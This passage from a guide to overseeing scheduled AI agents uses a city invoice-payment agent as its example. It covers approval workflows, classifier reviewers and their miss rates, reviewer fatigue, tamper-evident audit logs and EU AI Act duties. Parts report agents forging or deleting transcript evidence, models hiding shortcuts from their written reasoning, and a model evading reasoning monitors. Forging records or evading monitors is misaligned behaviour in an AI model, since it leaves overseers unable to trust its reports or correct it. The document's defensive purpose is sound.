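Their own system, Prudentia, reached 59.1% by giving the planning model the labels and rules in advance. The model could then avoid opening untrusted text unnecessarily, whereas earlier agents found out about a rule only by breaking it. All these figures are based on the assumption that a call is safe if it passes the checks, but the checks deal with attacks, not honest mistakes such as picking the wrong delivery note.

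An agent can also often do the same job with fewer permissions. Zhou and Zhang describe two ways to prepare a report from approved records. One processes the records on the organisation's own computer, and the other collects more data and sends it to an outside analysis service. The outside plan may need all of its permissions, so removing unneeded ones wouldn't reveal that the local plan does the same job while disclosing less. Similarly, when a supplier sends a scan, the invoice agent can use a text-recognition program on the city's machine or upload the scan to a website.

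Models don't reliably make the less intrusive choice on their own. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. For a recurring task, the simplest remedy is to leave the powerful tool out. If an agent needs both the powerful tool and a more limited one, its harness could show it the permissions each plan would use and have it look first for a plan that fits the permissions it already has.

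Sometimes no single plan is the least intrusive. One plan might read confidential files inside the city, while another might send a harmless-looking extract outside it. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes how MiniScope, a system that selects permissions for a plan, handles such cases by giving each permission a numerical weight and minimising the total. The result depends on the weights, so the principal should set them rather than the agent.

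If an agent has no adequate plan within its permissions, a staged grant can widen them without allowing everything at the start. Zhou and Zhang suggest first authorising limited exploration, which often needs less access than the work itself, and then asking separately for any further permissions the chosen plan needs. The Model Context Protocol similarly recommends that agents start with minimal permissions and request more as they need them. In Shi and colleagues' test, only a small share of rule changes needed approval, which suggests that such requests can be rare, although the tasks were short and simulated.

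The city could apply the same idea over months. In January, the invoice agent only reads invoices and lists the payments it would have made, and the clerks compare the list with their own work. In February, it drafts payments of up to €5,000 to established suppliers. If the drafts match what the clerks would have done, the city raises the limit in March. The clerks continue to handle new suppliers, because the city has no trusted account numbers to check those suppliers' invoices against.

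## How people approve and supervise the work

The city's policy check blocks drafts that conflict with the city's records, but it can't catch every mistake. If the agent matches an invoice to the wrong delivery from the right supplier, the draft may still pass because the amount is within the limit. People have to find errors like this. Since nobody watches the run, the city has to decide what a person checks, when, and what the agent does if nobody responds.

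### Approval before the action

The strictest arrangement requires a person to approve each action. In manual mode, Claude Code shows each command before running it, and the user accepts or refuses it. During a scheduled run, nobody is there to answer. According to Anthropic, the permission prompt waits in the session until somebody opens the run and responds. An invoice agent that needed approval for every draft would stop at the first invoice. An officer who arrived at 08:30 would have to answer 40 prompts one at a time, waiting while the agent worked between them.

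One approval can instead cover a batch. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. Session approval is quicker, but it covers actions that the user hasn't seen yet. The city's payments officer avoids this problem because the agent finishes its drafts before she starts. She sees a list of them, each with its supplier, amount, account and order, and releases them together. Her approval should cover exactly that list, so if another draft appears while she is reading, the bank should ask her again. If she is off sick, the suppliers wait for payment, so she needs a deputy.

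If the city trusts the agent with small payments, it could require approval only above a threshold, such as €5,000. OpenAI advises showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. An officer can judge "Pay €9,000 to the paving firm, account ending 0417, for order 4471", unlike "use the payment service". If nobody answers, the agent can leave the large payment waiting and carry on with the rest. The request should expire after a day or two, so that nobody approves a payment on Monday for an invoice the supplier corrected on Friday.

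A reviewer may also need an option between approving an action and rejecting it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a feature of Amazon's Bedrock Agents that returns control to a person, who can change the details or add information before the action takes effect. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works in a web browser, has a "watch mode" that requires a user to actively supervise it on sensitive sites such as email, so a scheduled run can't use that mode.

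Glean, which sells workplace search and agents, has people decide before the first run what a scheduled agent may do. According to Glean's *Security Best Practices for Scheduled Triggers Agents*, these agents don't ask for confirmation during a run. An administrator chooses which tools may change data without confirmation, and background runs can't use the others unattended. Organisations can also have a moderator review each agent before it is published. This is closer to granting authority than to approving an action, because nobody has consented to any particular action.

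### A model in place of the approver

Claude Code's auto mode sends risky actions to a second model, a classifier, which allows or blocks them. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing the current project need no check. For most other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow an action, or the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain hidden instructions.

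Claude Code's classifier first gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking, which stops 8.5% of harmless actions. If the verdict is to block, the classifier reconsiders the action with written reasoning, which cuts the share of harmless actions it blocks to 0.4%. The agent receives the reason for a block and tries a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks a person.

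Scheduled tasks on Anthropic's cloud normally start in auto mode. If the number of blocked actions reaches the limit at, say, 06:10, a prompt waits in the session, as it would if a person had to approve each action. When a program runs Claude Code without a user interface, Claude Code ends the process instead. The unfinished work is lost, but another program can easily detect the failure, whereas a waiting prompt may go unnoticed until a supplier complains.

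The classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, though with so few cases the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said earlier as consent. This could be a particular problem for scheduled agents, because the saved prompt is usually the only message from the user. A vague instruction such as "sort out any payment problems" might be treated as consent to almost anything.

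OpenAI has a similar system for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative set of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the agent's sandbox, a confined part of the computer, and needed no approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and asked the user about the other three.

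In tests on artificial cases, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted and 99.3% of prompt injections in the main categories. However, testers misled it into approving commands, and it does not review what the agent does inside the sandbox. According to OpenAI, the reviewer only handles approval requests, so an owner who sets Codex never to ask for approval, to keep a nightly run from getting stuck, also removes the reviewer.

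OpenAI advises that a reviewing model should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. The city could still add a classifier to its policy check to catch odd behaviour that its rules don't cover.

### Checking after the run

Checking all 10,000 invoices at three minutes each would take 500 hours a year. Reviewing a random 10% would take 50 hours. If 50 invoices in the year are wrong, the sample will contain about five of them, so most of the errors will get through. A sample is useful mainly for estimating how often the agent goes wrong and for finding patterns, such as a discount from one supplier that the agent repeatedly misses.

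A smaller sample can do much of this. If 300 invoices picked at random are all correct, the city can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. Checking them takes 15 hours. That still allows for up to 100 wrong invoices a year. If 50 of the year's invoices were wrong, a sample of 300 would miss all of them 22% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the clerk picks the invoices at random from the whole year and notices every error in them. If she noticed 40% of the errors, a clean sample of 300 would show only that the error rate is below about 2.5%.

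Sampling is the easiest form of supervision to neglect, because the agent keeps running even if nobody does the review. The city could make the review a condition of the grant, so that the broker stops issuing the agent's credentials when the monthly sample is two weeks late.

Clerks can also review the exceptions that the agent reports. In the earlier example, the agent set aside 300 invoices a year, including 40 of the 50 it would have got wrong. A clerk's list of exceptions would look the same whether the agent had missed 10 other errors or 500, so finding 40 errors a year will make her feel that the arrangement is working even if it isn't. The city should therefore draw its random sample from the 9,700 invoices that the agent didn't set aside. The affected suppliers go unpaid until someone deals with the exceptions, so the harness should alert the accounts manager if nobody has done so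 after a few days.

How many exceptions people must review depends on more than the agent's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases and 29.6% of the second's, presumably because the second system was better at identifying its doubtful cases.

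Handing over a case can also affect how the person decides it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with severe breathing problems. On the cases where the AI tended to be wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time on their own and 50% when they saw its predictions. Hiding the wrong predictions and telling the clinicians that the AI deferred to them restored part of the lost accuracy, but they left more patients untreated than they had without AI. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A clerk could also misinterpret a bare "not matched", so the agent's note should include the reason, such as the eight missing tonnes.

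### How often people catch errors

Users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic article. These rates are weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If 0.5% of the city's drafts are wrong, an officer who releases all of them unread is right 99.5% of the time. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is more revealing, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

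Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits approval fatigue, the habit of accepting requests without reading them after seeing too many. The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for auto mode. Real owners may be more careful, but they would have to refuse several times as many dangerous commands to match auto mode.

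As developers gain experience, they seem to approve fewer of an agent's actions individually and instead watch it work. In a study by Anthropic, new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. By 750 sessions, that share had passed 40%, and the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent had risen from about 5% to 9%, Blockchain News reported. This is a sensible way to supervise an agent at your desk, but it doesn't work for a scheduled run at 06:00, when nobody is there to interrupt.

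Checking finished work is difficult too. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, and in 79% of the misses they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

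In 65 of the 71 cases, people did something beyond the required test, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the total should have been zero. Similarly, if the likely error in a payment draft is a wrong quantity, a payments officer won't catch it by confirming that every draft has an order number.

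Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct result had come in between. The second group had only six people, so this is no more than a hint that vigilance fades quickly. It is still worrying for the city, whose officer would see about 199 correct drafts for every wrong one.

A better display may not help much. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people use a web agent that listed its steps. One participant trusted a log entry that listed three items in a shopping basket when the browser showed two. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on another 12 people. With the new display, participants found errors faster, but their accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%,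 too small a difference to mean much with 12 people. When they wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The officer should therefore work from the bank's own list of drafts and treat the agent's summary as a guide.

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In the experiment closest to invoice work, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. People who had to correct each figure they marked as wrong accepted more wrong figures. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, and people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. If releasing a draft takes one click and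 rejecting it means filling in a form, the city should expect staff to release too many drafts.

Expertise only partly protects people from accepting wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists received AI suggestions for 40 mammograms, and 12 of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

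Some evidence suggests that such experiments overstate the problem. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and no bias in four. Several of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in. When experts did tasks similar to their usual work, the bias was much weaker or absent. An officer who is accountable for every payment she releases may well do better than Anthropic's testers, but the city would have to measure this to know.

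### Testing the reviewers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether reviewers notice them. The city could add two false drafts a month to the officer's list and set the finance system to block them if she releases them. If she caught 18 of the 24 in a year, her detection rate would be about 75%. Finding no errors in a sample of 300 checked the same way would then put the error rate below about 1.3%. The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones, since an absurd amount is much easier to notice than a wrong delivery note.

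The paper also recommends moving reviewers between tasks to prevent fatigue, and recommends against letting people give approvals that benefit them. So a manager whose budget depends on the agent's success shouldn't review the drafts.

Sending reviewers fewer cases can also help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to its reviewer with one that refers 500, and argues that beyond some point more referrals make the system less safe, because tired reviewers start approving everything. The argument is based on modelling rather than a study of people, but the decline among Anthropic's testers is consistent with it. Attackers could exploit reviewers' fatigue by flooding them with harmless requests before sending a harmful one.

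### The dispute in US agencies

US officials disagree about whether a person must stay "in the loop", controlling whether an AI tool starts or stops an action. Ankur Saini, a technology chief at the Department of Transportation, argued that the human has to get out of the loop for the most ambitious uses. "Otherwise your human will always be your limiting factor," he said (FedScoop, *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*). One of the department's agencies, which regulates lorry and bus companies, handles about 500,000 inspections a year and suspects that it misses many fraudulent companies. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said cuts to staff and contracts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (FedScoop, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

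At the same event as Saini, Melody Bell of the Department of Energy said, "We'll never take the human being out of the equation". Tiffany Swygert of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which runs public health insurance, said her agency would never replace humans because its work is too complex.

Saini's figure of 500,000 inspections a year can be used to test the argument that there are too many cases for people to review. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take 25,000 hours a year, or about 14 full-time employees. At 30 minutes each, it would take about 140. Whether reviewing every case is workable depends on how long a proper check takes. Saini didn't give that time, and Rojas gave no staffing figures. Quick checks of every case may not be worth even 14 salaries if reviewers behave like Anthropic's testers.

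Sampling avoids most of this work, because the sample needed depends very little on the total. Checking a random sample of 300 inspections would take 15 hours and, if it found no errors, would put the error rate below about 1%, just as it does for the city. But 1% of 500,000 inspections is 5,000 that could contain errors. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks with no errors found, or 150 hours. Saini and Rojas are right that approving everything scales badly, but this isn't a reason to do without supervision.

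Bell and Swygert have the stronger case where one mistake seriously harms somebody, such as a wrongful refusal of medical cover, because a sample checked afterwards comes too late for that person. Even then, review helps only if the reviewer notices the error. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. An agency that keeps human reviewers but lets their expertise decline would still pay for review without getting much of the benefit.

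The two sides may also disagree less than their slogans suggest. Saini wants to hand over "benign decisions", such as asking a company for documents, and Rojas would let agents run alone only with minimal privileges and good risk management. Neither Bell nor Swygert said that a person must approve every action. An agent can send requests for missing documents without prior review, with a sample checked later, and hold any order that takes a company off the road until an inspector reviews it.

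### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. These duties don't apply yet. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

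The invoice agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants or decides who qualifies for public benefits generally would be. Article 14 requires that the person overseeing such an agent can intervene, though it doesn't require a person to approve each action. An approval prompt that nobody reads, or an officer with no power to reverse a decision, would therefore be hard to defend.

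Article 14 requires people to confirm each result only when a system identifies somebody remotely from biometric data, such as a face in camera footage. The organisation may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate for police, border and asylum authorities can exempt them.

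## What the records can prove

Suppose a street-lighting firm writes to the city in March to dispute a payment that the invoice agent prepared on Friday 4 December. Nobody watched the run, and the payments officer released the draft along with 36 others. The city has to work out what happened from its own logs and any records other organisations have kept.

### The fields of an audit record

An audit record needs at least seven fields: the principal, the agent, the task, the action with its arguments, the policy decision, the approval and the result. For the firm's invoice, number 2304, they might look like this:

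| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Principal | The city; grant issued by the accounts manager, valid until 31 December 2026 |
| Agent | invoice-agent, run of 4 December at 06:00, with the versions of the model, prompt and tools |
| Task | Match each day's invoices to purchase orders and prepare payments for those that agree |
| Action and arguments | create_draft: supplier 142, delivery note 8817, account ending 5528, €1,950 |
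| Policy decision | Allowed under payment rules, version 6; amount owed €1,950 |
| Approval | None at this stage |
| Result | Bank created draft 70518 at 06:09:33 |

An action's arguments should be recorded as carefully as the action itself, because "create_draft" without an amount or an account would be useless in a dispute. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that the IETF working group's draft on agent identity lists seven minimum audit fields, which include the requested action but not arguments such as the recipient of an email.

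The approval field is empty because the officer releases the draft about three hours later. Her release is recorded in a separate entry that refers to this one.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a more detailed record that separates the action the model proposed from the one the software carried out. The two can differ, for instance when a connector resends a request without informing the model. The record also includes a hash of each document the agent used, which is a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file changes. With these hashes, an investigator could trace a strange payment to the invoice that contained a hidden instruction.

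### Building a hash chain

Anyone who can edit the log can change a recorded amount from €1,950 to €9,150, perhaps to hide an overpayment. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. The software calculates a hash for each entry from the previous entry's hash, the entry's sequence number and the entry itself. Kodathala's gateway does this for every policy decision, using the standard hash function SHA-256.

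A much simpler function is enough to show how the chain works. Each entry's hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 31, adding the sequence number and the amount in euros, and dividing by 997. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

| Entry | Amount | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €640 | 0 | 31 × 0 + 1 + 640 = 641 | 641 |
| 2 | €1,950 | 641 | 31 × 641 + 2 + 1,950 = 21,823 | 886 |
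| 3 | €975 | 886 | 31 × 886 + 3 + 975 = 28,444 | 528 |

If somebody changes the second amount to €9,150, an auditor who recalculates the hash gets 110, while the log still has 886. If the forger then replaces 886 with 110, the third entry still lists 886 as the previous hash. Correcting that changes the third hash to 400, so the forger must also change every later entry. Deleting the second entry leaves a gap in the sequence numbers, and renumbering the later entries changes their hashes.

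The simple function is easy to get around because adding €997 to an amount doesn't change the hash. SHA-256 has no publicly known weakness of this kind.

But a forger who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash after the altered entry, which takes a computer a moment, and produce a valid chain whose last hash is 400. He can also delete the last entry, because the first two form a valid chain without it. The city can detect either change only if someone out of the forger's reach has a record that entry 3 had the hash 528. Kodathala suggests sending the latest hash to storage that nobody can overwrite, or to a public log.

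The agent itself could forge the records. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, into an incident at OpenAI this year. The investigators documented attempts to forge, edit or delete evidence in the agents' transcripts.

Sending out the latest hash more often protects more of the log. If the harness emails the hash to the city's outside auditor at the end of each run, an intruder who takes over the computer at noon can't secretly alter that morning's entries, though he can still control everything the log records from then on.

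Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their hashes on a public blockchain, at a measured cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. They think this is worthwhile mainly when two organisations are in dispute and never agreed on a neutral party to hold the hashes. For internal audits, they consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient.

### Erasing old content

The city may have to delete an old invoice, but removing its entry would break the chain. Kodathala solves this by putting only a hash of the content in the entry and storing the content separately in encrypted form. When the retention period ends, the software deletes the content, marks the entry as redacted and adds a new entry for the deletion. An auditor can still verify the chain because the content itself was never part of the calculation. The auditor can confirm that the gateway allowed a payment at 06:09 but can no longer read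 the invoice.

The hash of short, predictable content can still reveal that content. Anyone with the hash of an account number and a list of the city's suppliers and their account numbers can hash each number on the list until one matches. The software can prevent this by adding a long random number to short content before hashing it, and deleting that number along with the content.

### A valid chain over a false record

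A hash chain protects the integrity of a log, meaning that nobody has changed the entries since the software running the agent wrote them, but not its completeness, meaning that every action has an entry. If the software creates 38 drafts and records 37, the chain of 37 entries is still valid and matches every copy the auditor holds.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of a coding agent called aider and made the harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left the model's reply out of the log, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs. This was predictable, because a hash calculation doesn't test whether an entry is true, but companies often present signed or chained logs as proof that the records are true.

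Logs can also have gaps when nobody is cheating. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but it records neither the reply nor the rejection. When Dai and colleagues ran it unmodified with GPT-5.5, 19 of 28 logs lacked tool calls the model had made. An investigator reading one of those logs could not tell that anything was missing.

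Careful reading doesn't reliably expose a false log. Researchers made one change in each of 115 logs, then asked three AI models whether the altered logs and the originals had been tampered with. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%. The researchers had reworked their changes until they were hard to spot, so readers would probably catch a larger share of clumsy forgeries.

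Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software. Three keep a log that the software itself writes, and the other thirteen keep no comparable record. A language model made these judgements by reading the source code, and a model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16. The researchers' human check covered other properties, not this one.

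### Claims that records can settle

Many statements about agents are too vague for any record to confirm or refute. Zhao adapts a rule from auditing, in which an accountant should not start checking a statement until there are suitable criteria and obtainable evidence. A claim about an agent becomes auditable once somebody has specified:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period covered
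- the records needed, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The claim is then supported, contradicted or undecidable. When it is undecidable, the auditor must name the missing record.

In Zhao's constructed case, a firm has an agent that summarises documents and emails them, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao narrows the claim to every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Under version 3 of the firm's policy, a signed-in person must approve a grant before such an email leaves, and the grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash. One approval can cover several documents for the same recipient. The evidence comes from the agent's log, the authorisation server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

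An auditor who has only the agent's configuration cannot determine whether the claim is true. The configuration includes an approval step and lets the agent write to any address, but it does not show what the agent sent in March.

The logs for 4 March match. The authorisation server recorded the user's approval at 10:02:11, the agent sent the email three seconds later, and the gateway delivered it a second after that, with the same recipient and attachment. This email met the policy, but it cannot prove the claim, which covers the whole month.

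Two days later, the gateway delivered an email to a press address. The agent's log shows a confirmation in the chat window under the user's account, but the authorisation server's log, which is complete for the period, has no matching grant. This one email is enough to contradict the claim about March. The user may well have wanted to send it, but the auditor can establish only that the agent's own interface logged a confirmation and that the policy required a grant from the authorisation server.

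For another email, the agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its data. A grant may have existed, so this email is undecidable. Zhao would report the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

Finally, the agent's log is signed and its hash chain verifies, but it lists three emails where the gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have sent it from the same account. Without another record that shows who sent it, there is no way to tell. A separate account for the agent, or an actor claim in the token, would have helped to tell these cases apart.

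A single unapproved email refutes the claim that the agent sent only approved emails, but supporting the claim requires evidence that no unapproved email went unrecorded. Zhao proves that an agent's own log can never provide this evidence. Suppose an agent sends two approved emails in March and logs both. Its log would be identical if it had also sent a third email without approval and left it out, so no rule that reads only the log can be right to answer "supported". Signing the log doesn't help, since the signatures would be valid in both cases.

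The proof assumes that the agent's side may omit actions but never invents them, and that independent parties record accurately. Zhao didn't test the method with real auditors or run an agent for the example. Still, the claim form is easy to fill in for the city's own statement that "an officer approves every payment":

| Element | The city's claim |
|---|---|
| Policy | Payment rules, version 6: a signed-in payments officer must release each draft |
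| Actions and period | Every payment made from a draft by invoice-agent, 1–30 November 2026 |
| Records and writers | Logs of drafts, releases and payments, all written by the bank |
| Verdict | Contradicted if a complete release log lacks a matching release for any payment; supported if the logs are complete and every payment has an earlier release for the same amount and account; otherwise undecidable |

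The bank's logs could support this claim, but they couldn't show whether the officer had read what she released. The experiments on human review suggest that she may not have.

### Comparing two records

To find out whether its log is complete, the city has to compare it with an independent record, such as the bank's log, in both directions. Suppose the city's log for 4 December lists 37 drafts. A program takes each draft in the bank's log and looks for it in the city's. A draft with no match is an action that the harness didn't record. The program then looks in the bank's log for each draft in the city's. A draft with no match there either never reached the bank or never existed. Comparing totals wouldn't be enough, because one missing entry and one invented entry would leave both logs at 37.

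The bank's log covers only what reaches the bank. If the agent skipped an invoice, the city can find out by checking that log against the mail server's list of messages. If the agent paid somebody through another service, neither record would show the payment. Zhao therefore recommends routing every consequential action through a component that the agent doesn't control and that keeps its own log. This works only if the agent has no other route, so the evidence, like the security, depends on the network limits described earlier.

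Dai and colleagues built a general version of this comparison for coding agents. Any harness has to exchange text with a model and act on a computer, so they recorded both from outside the harness. They compared this record with the harness's log in both directions and exposed all 28 omissions and fabrications that the hash chain had missed. In a harder test, they set the comparison rules before the logs existed. The method found 64 of 66 alterations and gave no false alarms on 84 clean logs.

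In an earlier test, the method flagged 37 of 115 clean logs before the researchers added exemptions, some of which they wrote after reading the logs. No run lasted more than seven minutes.

The hardest case is a harness that falsifies what both the model and the auditor see. In 14 runs, the researchers changed any failing software test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log, so the outside copy of the model's traffic also contained the false result. But the computer had separately recorded that the test program ended with an error, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. If the city's harness showed the model a false delivery note, a log of the model's input would look normal, and only the order system's own records would reveal the change.

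Whoever keeps the outside record could also rewrite it. Dai and colleagues checked their record against the model provider's copies, and all 708 calls matched exactly. The city could ask its AI provider for such copies, if its contract allows it.

### Signed receipts

A city that uses a dozen services would have to obtain and compare a dozen logs. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that each service sign a receipt for every request it gets from an agent. In the proposed system, called Sello, a draft payment would work like this:

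1. The city's login server puts the city's public encryption key into the agent's signed access token. Anyone can encrypt with this key, but only the city can decrypt the result.
2. The agent sends its request and the token to the bank.
3. The bank creates the draft or refuses, then writes a receipt with the agent's identifier, the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and the response.
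4. The bank encrypts the receipt with the city's key, signs it with its own, and submits it to a public log that independent witnesses help to verify.
5. The city finds its receipts by searching for the hash of the token, checks the bank's signature and decrypts them.

The harness can't forge a receipt without the bank's signing key. It also can't swap the city's encryption key for another, because that would invalidate the token's signature. If a thief steals the bank's signing key and backdates a receipt, the public log still shows when the receipt arrived.

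The receipt contains only a hash of the request, not the amount, so the city has to keep its own copy of the request. A matching hash then proves that this copy is what the bank received. The city also needs the hash of each token to find the receipts. If the agent gets a new token every morning, the city needs 250 hashes a year, which the broker that issues the credentials could store.

Figuera acknowledges several limits of Sello. An agent that calls no participating service produces no receipts, so its owner can't tell whether it was idle or acted elsewhere. A bank that conspires with whoever runs the agent can sign false receipts. The public log could return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten would pass every check. An owner who loses the decryption key can never read the old receipts.

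The largest obstacle is that no service had adopted Sello when Figuera wrote the paper in May, and services have little reason to. Receipts take few resources, about half a millisecond of computing and half a kilobyte of storage each, plus the time needed to send them to the log. Figuera hopes that regulators will require receipts or that payment companies will make them a condition of settlement. Until then, a city will probably do better by requiring access to the bank's ordinary logs in its contract.

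### The agent's own explanation

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the harness can store it. The invoice agent might write, "The delivery note lists the same quantity as the invoice, so I will create the draft." The model can write that sentence whether or not it looked anything up, so the order system's log of the lookup is better evidence that it checked.

Training could also change a model's written reasoning without changing its behaviour. If a developer penalised a model for writing about shortcuts, the model might learn to keep taking them but leave them out of its reasoning. Somebody who read only the reasoning would then think the model had improved.

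Readable reasoning may still be unreliable. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi says that Google's model of that name writes readable reasoning by default but can often defeat monitoring of it when it has a motive, though its performance on hard tasks then suffers somewhat. An auditor can therefore take an admission in the reasoning seriously but can conclude little from the lack of one.

Readers tend to give an agent's words too much weight. Dai and colleagues asked their AI examiners to quote the evidence for each answer and say whether the answer rested on anything besides the agent's own statements. The examiners overstated the share of answers that did by 18 to 55 percentage points. When the researchers added a false closing sentence to a log and asked Claude Sonnet 5 only what had happened in the run, it quoted the sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

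Bindschaedler and colleagues leave written reasoning out of their audit record. They argue that it varies between models and versions and raises privacy problems, and that some model providers may forbid customers to log it. A sensible compromise for the city would be to keep the reasoning separately from the audit record for a few weeks, to help find faults.

### What current products log

OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) lists the events the company logs for business agents, including the start, completion or failure of each run, the agent's messages, each connector call, changes to triggers, and every time the agent reads or changes its memory. Enterprise and education customers can export these logs in files that OpenAI describes as immutable. Events normally appear within 30 minutes and can appear twice, so the customer's software has to use their identifiers to remove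 duplicates.

An immutable file prevents a customer's own staff from altering the record. A city clerk who wanted to hide a payment, for example, couldn't edit OpenAI's export. But OpenAI also operates the harness, so the log isn't an independent record of what the harness did, and immutability doesn't guarantee that every event was logged.

GitHub's audit log can mark an action as an agent's and identify the user it acted for, according to GitHub's *Enterprise AI controls & the agent control plane are in public preview*. The log also lists which agent sessions started, finished or failed. GitHub both runs its own agent, Copilot, and writes the log of what it does. When another company's agent works on GitHub, the log is independent of that company, but it may show only the name of the person whose account the agent used.

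### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially. They must also help the provider monitor the system after its release and help the organisations that use it monitor its operation. The European Commission's *Recital 71* explains that authorities need such records to assess whether a system complies with the Act.

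The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as job screening and benefits decisions. According to the AI Act Documents page for *Article 12*, it applies from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by Annex I, which deals with regulated products. The human oversight duties in Article 14 start on the same dates. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs for at least six months.

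Even for a high-risk agent, Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A log written entirely by the harness could satisfy it. Technical standards may add detail. Zhao mentions an international standard on AI logging that had reached its final draft in August and a European one awaiting approval, but had not been able to read either.

### Full logs and privacy

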